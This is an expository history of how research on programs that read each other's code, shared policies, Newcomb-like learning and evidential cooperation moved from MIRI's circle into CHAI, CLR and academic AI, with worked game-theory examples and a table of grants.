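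In most AI research, designers give a system a fixed objective and try to make it pursue it well. CHAI says in *Research* that any first attempt to write down human values as a formula will be wrong in important ways. It therefore works on systems that are uncertain about their objective and defer to people because of that uncertainty. Its standard model is the assistance game, in which a person and a robot both receive the person's payoff, but the robot has to learn what that payoff is.

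Assistance games have little to do with predictors or copies, but they do involve agents that reason about each other. CHAI's main research areas also include the foundations of rational agency, multi-agent problems and limited rationality. Someone who wanted to study programs that read each other's code would not have had to argue that the topic belonged at CHAI.

The way CHAI operated probably helped too. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, describes it as part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and supported by gifts from independent donors. Gifts usually leave researchers freer to choose their questions than project grants do. CHAI (2022) explained that it also saw engaging with mainstream AI researchers as part of its task, so its members had good reason to write for the large conferences.

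### Critch, Dennis and the interns

Andrew Critch took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley and attended two MIRI workshops in 2013, including the one in April that led to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He later became a research fellow at MIRI. MIRI listed his affiliation as MIRI in November 2016 and as UC Berkeley in November 2017, so he changed posts between those dates. According to CHAI's *Our People* page, he is a part-time research scientist there and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI. His stated interests still include logical uncertainty and open-source game theory, the study of games between programs that can read each other's code.

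Critch therefore brought the subject to CHAI. He also wrote two papers with Russell, in 2018 and 2019, on how one system should act for several people at once, a question closer to CHAI's programme. The staff page does not list who paid his salary, but CHAI depends on gifts, so its donors are the most likely source.

As a Berkeley student, Michael Dennis attended a two-day MIRI workshop on agent foundations in March 2017. MIRI intended the workshop for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked with it much. Dennis went on to do research at CHAI, whose publication list includes eight papers from 2020 to 2023 that he and Russell co-wrote. Russell clearly worked closely with Dennis, whether or not he was the formal supervisor. Only one of the eight papers is about open-source game theory, and the others cover subjects such as comparing reward functions and finding weaknesses in game-playing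 systems. The workshop may have introduced Dennis to MIRI's questions, but Critch, a co-author on three of the eight papers, is at least as likely to have done so.

The joint weekend for MIRI's and CHAI's interns in July 2018 had less visible results. Four of the five CHAI interns, Jordan Alexander, Lawrence Chan, Aaron Tucker and Alex Turner, later appear on CHAI's publication list, but their first papers there are about learning what people want or making systems act cautiously, which CHAI already studied. Linda Linsefors, who came from MIRI's side, later co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar* lists her co-authors as Caspar Oesterheld and two others, none of whom attended the weekend.

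### Programs that search for proofs about each other

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. They ask what two given programs will do when they play each other, and argue that this question comes before the one Tennenholtz had asked, which was when such programs are in equilibrium. In their view, it makes little sense to describe designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee the result of even one game.

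Two of their programs search every string of up to *k* characters for a proof of what their opponent will do. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is essentially FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if its limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

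When the limit on proof searches is large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. This is surprising because CUPOD seems the nicer of the two. It defects only when it has proved that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits a cooperator. DUPOC is more defensive, and never lets a defector exploit it. Two CUPODs might be expected to cooperate because each can defect only if it first proves that the other will, which depends on what the other proves about it, and so on without end. This regress seems to imply that both searches fail and both programs cooperate by default.

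The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch published in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, but it uses the statement "both CUPODs defect", since a proof of that statement in at most *k* characters would make both programs defect. By Critch's theorem, a single proof then shows that two CUPODs defect for every limit above some threshold. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* mostly means writing out *k*, which takes about log *k* characters. Once *k* is large enough, the whole proof fits within the limit, so both programs find it and defect. Replacing "defect" with "cooperate" throughout gives the result for DUPOC.

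Critch and colleagues presented the DUPOC case to a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

Two further programs reason about what their own cooperation would imply:

| Program | Rule | Result against itself, for large *k* |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect unless it proves that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
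| CUPOD | Cooperate unless it proves that the opponent defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defect if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Both defect |

CIMCIC is the closest of these to a decision theory, because it chooses by checking what would follow from its own action. The same kind of argument shows that two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each will cooperate only if the other does. However, CIMCIC still uses "if" in the sense of material implication, so it doesn't solve the problem of counterfactuals that MIRI's researchers had struggled with.

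The results also hold for programs that act partly at random. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least that probability. If *q* is at least one half and the limit is large, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% when *q* is 90%.

### From programs to institutions

Critch and colleagues wrote for economists and policy-makers as well as computer scientists, and applied their results to human institutions. They regard two companies that inspect each other's records and staff as partly open-source. If each company's policy is to cooperate once it knows the other will, a signed statement that both will cooperate could be self-fulfilling. But companies that cooperate only because they do not understand each other could start to defect once they do. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions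 about to reveal their inner workings first adopt policies more like DUPOC's.

The paper is least secure where it applies results about programs to companies. A program's code determines what it will do, but a company's rules leave many decisions to people, who can change their minds after the rules are inspected. The theorems also require agents that can represent their own chains of reasoning and the resources needed to produce them. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but have not shown that companies do.

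Critch and colleagues also compare open-source games with ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a game that people play only once, an equilibrium requires each player to know somehow what the other will do. The researchers ask why players who can learn that much about each other can't also reveal commitments and do better than the Nash equilibrium. In some cases the players probably could. But a player can learn a rival's plan from a mediator or from custom without being able to check how the rival makes decisions, and DUPOC requires that check.

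### Ten open problems

Critch and colleagues list ten open problems, and three of them concern what happens when two particular programs meet. One is DUPOC against CUPOD. Each program can find the proof it is searching for only by showing that the other's search fails. If neither can show this, both take their default actions, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjecture this outcome but could not prove it.

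*Robust Cooperation* gave a method for working out the result of any match between programs of a certain kind, but the method assumes that the programs can search for proofs forever. Critch and colleagues ask for a version of the underlying logic that tracks the lengths of proofs, and for a program that uses it to report how long a search each player needs. They also ask whether PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators, has a version with limited resources, and how to design a program for a dilemma with a third option that is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Two other problems are to find conditions under which a population containing some DUPOCs would evolve to reward cooperation that is easy to verify, and to find a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem, which might make the argument easier to apply to institutions.

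The remaining practical problem is to write two DUPOCs that cooperate when run on an ordinary computer. Searching through all strings takes time exponential in the length of the proof, as Oesterheld had objected. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not matter, so programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. This is correct, but it works only if the designers already know which proof to look for. Critch and colleagues expect heuristic searches, like those in existing proof software, to be crucial in practice, and conjecture that such an implementation is possible.

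There is unusually good evidence that this question came from MIRI. Critch was at the workshop where *Robust Cooperation* began, proved the limited version of the paper's main tool, and then used that tool at CHAI with two Berkeley colleagues. The three cite the MIRI paper repeatedly and build several open problems on it. But they start from Tennenholtz and other game theorists, and they never discuss Newcomb's problem or causal decision theory, since the question in the form that reached Berkeley didn't require a view on either.

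The paper received limited academic attention. CHAI's publication list, whose newest entries are from 2023, gives no journal or conference for it. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and three others cite it in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), but they were already interested in such questions.

### One policy for a whole team

The second paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Scott Emmons, Critch and Russell at Berkeley wrote it with Oesterheld at Carnegie Mellon and Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke and Oxford. An earlier version had appeared at a workshop in 2021.

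Engineers who train a team of agents often give every member the same policy and improve it in small steps until no small change helps. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if all members receive the same payoff, no single member can then raise it by switching strategies, even to a very different one. Formally, every locally optimal symmetric strategy profile in such a game is a Nash equilibrium. "Symmetric" means that interchangeable players use the same strategy, and "locally optimal" means that no small change they all make together raises the payoff.

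For example, suppose two players share a policy for choosing between A and B. Each receives 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If the policy chooses A with probability *p*, their expected payoff is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/2 when *p* = 1/2. This peak is an equilibrium because if one player tosses a fair coin, the other expects 1/2 whatever it does, so neither can gain by switching alone. Emmons and colleagues use a similar game in which two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers. The payoff is 2 if the taxis go to different groups and 1 if they go to the same one, so the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which also peaks at *p* = 1/2.

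The proof shows that if one player could gain by switching alone, the team could gain from a small change to its policy, so that policy is not a local optimum. Suppose *p* is 0.4, so the expected payoff is 0.48. One player could raise it to 0.6 by always choosing A. Now suppose each player independently switches to A with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the old policy. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about 2ε, and this raises the payoff by 0.12. Both switch with probability ε², in which case they get nothing. For small ε, the second case is much rarer than the first, so the team gains overall. With ε at 0.1, the payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.4968.

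Not every equilibrium is a local optimum. If the players get 1 for choosing the same option and nothing otherwise, *p* = 1/2 is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst policy they could share. Players can also do much better by each following a different policy than by sharing a locally optimal one. In the original example, they would always get 1 if one chose A and the other B.

Such an optimum can also be unstable. If one player shifts to choosing A 60% of the time and the other shifts to 40%, their payoff rises to 0.52, and each then has reason to move further in the same direction. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a symmetric optimum is stable under small joint changes only if no player randomises. They also ran two learning methods on generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. In games with random payoffs, the best symmetric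 solution they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

### How the theorem relates to decision theory

A designer who picks one policy for every copy of an agent reasons much as updateless decision theory recommends. An individual copy that treats the others' behaviour as fixed and asks whether to deviate reasons causally. By the theorem, when every copy receives the same payoff, a copy that reasons causally has no reason to deviate from the best shared policy.

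In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the two ways of choosing lead to different actions. With the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier, two copies that each cooperate with probability *p* both expect to get 1 + *p*, so their best shared policy is always to cooperate. But a copy that defected alone would get 3 instead of 2. The theorem does not apply because defecting alone benefits one copy at the other's expense. If both cared only about their total payoff, the conflict would disappear, because defecting alone would lower the total from 4 to 3. The dispute between decision theories hardly arises in the class of games that Emmons and colleagues studied, so they did not have to take a side. A causal reasoner might still settle on a poor equilibrium in these games, such as the coin toss in the game that rewards matching choices.

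Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their proof resembles one in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, a 2016 forum post by Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possibilities in which more copies of the observer exist. ICML papers rarely cite forum posts, and this citation shows that at least one of the researchers knew MIRI's work on the question. It doesn't show that their theorem came from the post, whose result they describe as related but different.

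They consider a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein perhaps the closest to their own. It analyses people who cannot remember which of several identical decisions they are facing, such as a driver who does not know whether they have already passed the first exit. One can treat the driver's successive selves as players who share a strategy. R. A. Briggs and Wolfgang Schwarz, who also wrote about the theories that interested MIRI, had published on related problems in philosophy. Unlike open-source game theory at CHAI, this question could plausibly have come from several sources.

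The funding was just as mixed. Emmons and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation, a US Department of Energy fellowship programme, Open Philanthropy, CAIF and its funder, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI also employs Russell's executive assistant, who works at CHAI. Critch is among BERI's supporters, so he had ties to an organisation that funded his own paper. The acknowledgements give no amounts, so they do not show whether public or philanthropic money mattered more.

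Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell later wrote *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, which ML Anthology lists at ICML in 2025. Judging by its title, the paper extends CHAI's standard model to cases where the players see only part of the situation and one may interfere with what another observes. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon researchers were still working together, but on CHAI's main subject, and the paper concerns decision theory only in the broad sense that all game theory does.

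### A small share of CHAI's work

CHAI's publication list has roughly 840 entries, including some duplicates. About eight of them, or 1%, concern programs that read each other's code, agents that share a policy or resemble each other, evidential cooperation, or predictions that affect what they predict. Three more papers, by Joseph Halpern, cover choices that an agent would still endorse after making them and players who are partly transparent to each other. Including these raises the share to 1.3%, but Halpern is an established computer scientist with his own approach to these topics, so his papers are poor evidence of MIRI's influence.

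The percentage is only a rough guide, because much of the list has little to do with CHAI's programme, such as work on robotics and child psychology and a review of COVID-19 tests. But even if only half the entries reflected CHAI's own research, the share would be about 2%. Several of the eight also had lead authors who began working on such questions outside Berkeley, including Treutlein, who had spoken about Newcomb-like problems at the Munich workshop in 2018.

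### CHAI in 2026

CHAI's largest grant from Open Philanthropy, a five-year grant made in 2021, ended around the beginning of 2026. No available record shows what replaced it. By then, CHAI was bringing together far more people than MIRI's workshops ever had. CHAI reports that one of its workshops drew more than 200 people and over 60 speakers and panellists, with topics ranging from the effects of AI on society to defences against adversarial attacks.

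In September 2026 CHAI's website listed ten faculty members, led by Russell, at four universities, along with 13 researchers and research fellows. Some entries are years out of date, so the number working there may be smaller. Most of the 13 work on subjects such as reinforcement learning, recommender systems, AI policy and the ethics of autonomous systems. Among them, only Critch's entry mentions logical uncertainty or open-source game theory.

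## The Center on Long-Term Risk and its fellowships

Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein were both at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), before they worked with researchers at Berkeley. CLR is a London charity that tries to reduce "s-risks", which are risks of very large-scale suffering in the long-term future, particularly from advanced AI. It was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation until late 2021.

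Decision theory matters to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation concerned with suffering, because conflicts involving AI systems could cause suffering. If an AI system serves people who care about the welfare of others, a rival could gain leverage by threatening to cause suffering. Whether anyone makes such threats, and carries them out, depends on how the two sides bargain, what they can commit to, and how well they predict each other. Questions about prediction lead directly to Newcomb-like problems.

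### Clifton's research agenda

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton, then at CLR, turned this concern into a research programme. Clifton expected advanced AI to change how agents make credible commitments, how they modify themselves or build successors, and how accurately they model each other. Each change could make cooperation easier or conflict worse.

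Clifton starts from the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational states go to war. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. The third explanation is the weakest, because both sides would do better to draw lots than to fight. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. If they let a trusted simulator pick a winner with the same odds, they can expect 60 and 40. The other two problems remain, and both could work differently between programs that can inspect each other. Clifton's agenda therefore includes Tennenholtz's program equilibrium and "commitment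 races", in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat before the other does.

The last part of the agenda is about decision theory, and some of its questions concern agents with limited computing power. Such agents are logically uncertain, and Clifton notes that logical induction, MIRI's theory of that uncertainty, has flaws when used to make decisions. These agents also cannot consider every hypothesis. An agent might want to commit to a policy so that others can't exploit it, but hesitate because it suspects its model of the world is wrong.

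The other questions concern non-causal connections between agents. Clifton writes the expected utility of an act *a* as Σⱼ P(*a* → *o*ⱼ) *u*(*o*ⱼ), where the *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes and *u* is the agent's utility function. The arrow stands for the kind of dependence that the agent's decision theory uses, which may be causal, evidential or logical.

Clifton then assumes that causal decision theory is wrong and asks what follows. The most unusual of the four reasons given for this assumption is the evidentialist's wager. In a very large universe, one's choice may be evidence about the choices of a vast number of similar agents, so far more is at stake if evidential theory is right than if causal theory is. Someone unsure between the two should therefore act on the evidential one. Treutlein and Oesterheld defended this argument with William MacAskill and two others in *The Journal of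 Philosophy* in 2021. The argument requires comparing the stakes under both theories on a common scale, although the theories disagree about what an act achieves. A committed causal theorist need not accept that such a scale exists.

Clifton concedes that such tools may be of little use for understanding black-box machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy's advisors had the same main doubt about MIRI. The agenda draws on earlier writing by Treutlein, Oesterheld, Lukas Gloor and Daniel Kokotajlo. Michael Dennis, who later co-wrote CHAI's paper on open-source games, was among those who commented on drafts, so at least one Berkeley researcher had read some of this material by early 2020.

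### The fellowship and the fund

CLR has run a summer fellowship every year since 2020. Fellows spend about two months on their own project, usually in London, supervised by a CLR researcher. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship*, they usually receive £4,925 a month. The fellowship's main purpose is to develop fellows' careers, and most of the researchers CLR hired over the last four years had been fellows first. The same source includes testimonials from seven former fellows. Three took jobs at CLR, two went on to study or do other work with grants from CLR's fund, and two continued their doctorates. Lewis Hammond, one of the doctoral students, also began working part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF).

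In 2026, applicants who passed the first form answered written questions for one to three hours, took a research test of about eight hours, for which CLR paid them £350, and then had an interview. By then, the fellowship had moved away from decision theory. CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* gives priority to experiments on how language models develop malicious traits such as spite. It also invites work on bargaining, but does not list decision theory as a priority.

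The CLR Fund supports people elsewhere. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, on subjects as distant from decision theory as the welfare of wild animals. The fund's managers, currently three, decide by simple majority. These seven grants went to people working on decision theory, bargaining or learning among several agents:

| First payment | Recipient | Total | Purpose |
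|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Daniel Kokotajlo | $27,450 | A year free of teaching, to study interactions between AI systems with no causal contact |
| October 2019 | Arif Ahmed | $81,503 | A year free of teaching, to write on evidential decision theory |
| June 2020 | Johannes Treutlein | $144,579 | Master's degree at the University of Toronto |
| August 2020 | Anthony DiGiovanni | $83,343 | Three semesters of a doctorate in statistics at the University of Michigan |
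| May 2021 | Nisan Stiennon | $81,000 | A year of research on what it means for agents to cooperate |
| August 2021 | Caspar Oesterheld | $100,000 | Support during a doctorate in computer science |
| October 2021 | University of Michigan | $251,060 | Two years of research on bargaining agents under Michael Wellman |

The grants total about $769,000, roughly a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI, but their stated purposes are much more specific. The managers described Ahmed's grant as a contribution to foundational research that could eventually matter for AI strategy and safety. They also saw value in making people, especially academic philosophers, more aware of the ways causal reasoning falls short, and in gaining experience with academic grants. This is unusually direct evidence that a donor paid for work on a particular question in decision theory. It is weaker evidence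 that the money created Ahmed's interest in the question, since he had already published a book on the subject in 2014 and organised the Cambridge conference on self-prediction in 2015.

The managers hoped the Michigan grant would lead to publications by Wellman that drew more attention to bargaining problems among researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and that others would use the resulting tools. Wellman was already a senior professor affiliated with CHAI and had presented at a MIRI workshop. The managers disagreed about the merits of the research but decided it was worth the risk. Stiennon's project, in contrast, was to prove theorems about cooperation using reflective oracles, a tool from MIRI's circle.

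### Treutlein, Clifton and Cooper

Treutlein's route into academic AI is the best documented. He left a successful career in music for mathematics and machine learning, and worked at FRI. In the summer of 2018, when he also gave his Munich talk, he had a research fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he began building a mathematical model of cooperation between distant agents.

In June 2020 the CLR Fund awarded him 129,784 Canadian dollars for tuition and living costs at Toronto. It later added money because the pandemic delayed his start, and again when he extended his studies. Two of the three managers who made the first award had worked with him, a conflict of interest which they acknowledged and judged acceptable. They also recorded that he based his plan to study multi-agent reinforcement learning on the corresponding part of CLR's agenda, so CLR helped to shape his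 subject as well as pay for his degree. By his doctorate he had other funders, with a PhD fellowship from the Future of Life Institute and an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), CAIF's first technical report, lists Clifton third among more than 40 authors. Hammond, the first author, is the former summer fellow, and three others, Oesterheld, Wellman and Paolo Bova, had received CLR Fund grants or led work funded by them. Five authors thus had earlier ties to CLR, which also shares a funder with CAIF. This is good evidence of a common network, but the report's subject is much broader than decision theory.

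Emery Cooper studied mathematics at Cambridge and then biostatistics, and has helped decide the CLR Fund's grants since July 2021. One of the first grants went to Oesterheld. The managers supported it partly because they expected him to move to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), a new lab at Carnegie Mellon that matched his research priorities. Cooper later joined FOCAL, according to a biography reproduced by Granted AI, a grants directory.

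### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The idea most closely associated with this circle barely reached academic AI. It starts from a game that Clifton's agenda takes from Oesterheld, who based it on one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply C or D without talking to each other. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while replying D gives the sender $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. A causal reasoner replies D because it earns $5 more whatever the others do. An evidential reasoner may treat deciding to reply C as evidence that people who think alike will do the same. If that raises the probability that each of the others replies C by more than about 13 percentage points, the expected gain exceeds the $5 given up by not replying D.

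Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applied this reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilisations that can never affect each other, including some whose members reason much as people do but want different things. A person who gives some weight to these distant agents' values gains evidence that the agents give some weight to that person's values. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), could matter to people deciding how to do the most good. For example, campaigning for one's own moral values might be pointless if it is evidence that distant agents with opposing values are campaigning too.

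Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which nobody can talk. Each player has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. With very many players, what a player does for itself in its own part of the universe hardly affects its total, which depends on what everyone else does. Compromising is evidence that other types will help, but also that players of one's own type will give something up. A compromise therefore benefits a type only if

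- the gains from each other type, multiplied by the probability that another player is of that type, add up to more than
- the loss from one's own type's compromise, multiplied by the probability that another player is of one's own type.

This condition makes ECL less powerful than the letter game suggests, because adding more players multiplies the gains and the losses alike. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two types with equal resources, and the value of spending on either type's goals grows with the square root of the amount. Let *q* be each player's probability that another player is of the opposite type. Under the best symmetric compromise, each spends a share *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) on the other type's goals:

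| Probability *q* | Share given to the other type | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As *q* falls, players give less and also care less about what they get in return. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic instead.

The players also have to settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal, because it follows from plausible principles that they might all think of. To show that players could rationally keep to it, he uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act is best given what it indicates about the others' acts. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, but so is any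 outcome that everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium. The concept therefore permits cooperation without selecting a particular deal.

Smaller groups may also prefer a deal of their own. In one example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if they each pursue their own goals. An agreement among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two can pursue a shared goal and get 8 each, leaving the third with 5. No agreement gives the first two at least 8 and the third at least 15, so none is stable if the third insists on what it would get without cooperation. Treutlein leaves open how to choose the starting point for the bargaining, and whether a person can justify the inference "if I choose this compromise, others probably will too".

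DiGiovanni (2025) challenges that inference in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. On his model of decision-making, agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with the choices of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. The agents whose choices are evidence about a person's would then mostly want what that person wants, leaving little to trade. In terms of Treutlein's example, *q* would be small. CLR dates the piece to 26 December 2025, but the argument is older. Jim Buhler cites it in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* as written in 2023 and published in 2024.

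Buhler's own version, written in June 2023, explains why such a pattern is likely. Suppose Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against her pre-lunch self or against a random stranger elsewhere in the universe who accepts the same decision theory. Her choice is far better evidence about her earlier self than about the stranger. Buhler argues that when agents reason alike, it is usually because they share a history, which also tends to give them shared values. Even if some similar agents had different values, Alice could not find out what those values were. Buhler accepts ECL in theory but thinks it should not change what anyone does.

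The objection undermines the case for acting on ECL but does not refute it, because even a small *q* leaves some gain, and nobody has measured the correlations that either side assumes. DiGiovanni, whom the fund supported at Michigan before he took a research post at CLR, wrote on LessWrong that he did not consider the piece especially important compared with other topics.

CLR now states in its *Overview* that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is not currently one of its research priorities. An earlier version of that page, *Overview* (2017), which CLR updated until 2025, lists 23 items on ECL: reports, posts, talks and a podcast. Eight are by Lukas Finnveden, who worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. The closest to an academic publication is Oesterheld's talk at a conference on utilitarianism in July 2018. A lack of mathematics cannot fully explain the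 absence of academic publications, since Treutlein's report is 75 pages long and contains theorems. He wrote it mainly for altruists deciding what to work on, and finished it five years after he began.

### Newcomb-like problems in reinforcement learning

Another project from 2018 did reach a main AI conference, NeurIPS, in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, examines what ordinary learning algorithms do when the world responds to an agent's policy as well as its actions. In one example, a trial in which self-driving cars drive cautiously on randomly chosen days might show that caution is beneficial. But once other drivers know that the cars are always cautious, they may cut in front of the cars, making caution less beneficial than it was in the trial.

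In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, rewards and next states depend on the current state and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues let them also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the second box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. If the agent takes only the second box, the reward is 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the reward is 15 if the second is full and 5 if it is empty. The policy's expected reward is 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is to always take only the second box.

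A value-based learner estimates the reward of each act from experience, rather than comparing policies, and increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average, so the learner moves towards taking both and ends up with 5 instead of 10.

The central theorem generalizes this. If a learner comes to choose only the acts it rates highest, its estimates become accurate, and its policy converges, then the final policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent is following that policy. Philosophers had already discussed ratifiability as a standard of rational choice. The theorem instead uses it to describe the policies a learner can converge to, whether or not they are good.

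When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium. A learner that converges only to ratifiable policies can therefore settle only on defection when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In a game where both copies get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B and nothing otherwise, the learner could settle on B.

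The learner may also never settle on a policy. A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, but some algorithms cannot reach it. In a version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A common type of learner nearly always takes the action it rates highest, so it cannot follow this policy and keeps switching between cities. Bell and colleagues also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither of the two types of learner they tested ever settles in this game, but they could not prove it.

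Two choices in the model limit these results. If the predictor foresees the act with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and a learner would find that taking one box pays more. The results also apply only to learners that assign values to acts. Earlier work, including a 2001 paper by Albert and Heiner, had mostly studied learners that assign values to whole policies, which usually converge to the choice that evidential theory recommends. A designer who chooses whether a system assigns values to acts or policies therefore influences which decision theory it appears to follow.

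Reviewers could check all this without accepting any claim about distant civilisations or taking a side on Newcomb's problem. Clifton's agenda lists the decision procedures implicit in learning algorithms as a research topic, but the project began before the agenda appeared, at the first AI Safety Camp on Gran Canaria in early 2018. That was also before Linda Linsefors attended the joint weekend for MIRI's and CHAI's interns that July. Bell and colleagues thank FRI and the camp's funders and organisers for supporting the project, and Oesterheld also acknowledges a National Science Foundation award, but they give no amounts. By publication, Oesterheld was a doctoral student at Duke, James Bell was at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Joar Skalse was at Oxford and Linsefors was still an independent researcher.

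## Caspar Oesterheld's doctorate with Vincent Conitzer

Caspar Oesterheld's route from the forums to a computer science department is better documented than any other individual's, because he has described where several of his main ideas came from. He gave these accounts years later, but the dates, citations and acknowledgements in his papers mostly agree with them.

Oesterheld decided to work on AI in late 2009 or early 2010, when he was 15. A linear algebra course at the University of Hamburg had begun with the axioms of set theory, and he realised that a program could in principle use such axioms to find every provable theorem, though making it fast would be hard. This led him to read more widely about AI and later to study computer science. He was already interested in AI when he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's articles, first those on general AI and then those on AI safety, which persuaded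 him to think about safety and brought him into effective altruism.

Around 2015 Oesterheld had a call with two people from FRI about agents whose decisions are connected without any causal contact. Within a day or so he had the idea of evidential cooperation in large worlds, which he published two years later. He also worked at FRI. By 2021 he was a doctoral student of Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University. Both moved to Carnegie Mellon, where Oesterheld became assistant director of Conitzer's lab, FOCAL. Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld* lists him in the class of 2023, and his papers acknowledge a doctoral fellowship from the institute. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile from a training programme where he has been a mentor, he has since completed the doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

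### Surrogate goals

Before the doctorate, Oesterheld spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work over two years on how two factions with powerful AI systems might bargain. Much of that time went into narrow projects, such as how moral advocacy in China might affect future bargaining problems, but on most days he also returned to the general problem in discussions or on walks. In one conversation, he and Tobias Baumann discussed the familiar idea of giving an AI system values that would strengthen its bargaining position. The usual objection was that this is just another form of aggression. Oesterheld then wondered whether one could change the system's values in a way the other side would not mind. This led to the surrogate goal, which Baumann described online in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

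Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run part of his business. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she is $100 poorer and Bob loses customers. To avoid losing them, Bob can give his agent an extra goal in advance, so that it minds Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work, so she has no reason to object. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

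The scheme works only if Alice believes the agent has the extra goal. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might want his agent to be slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

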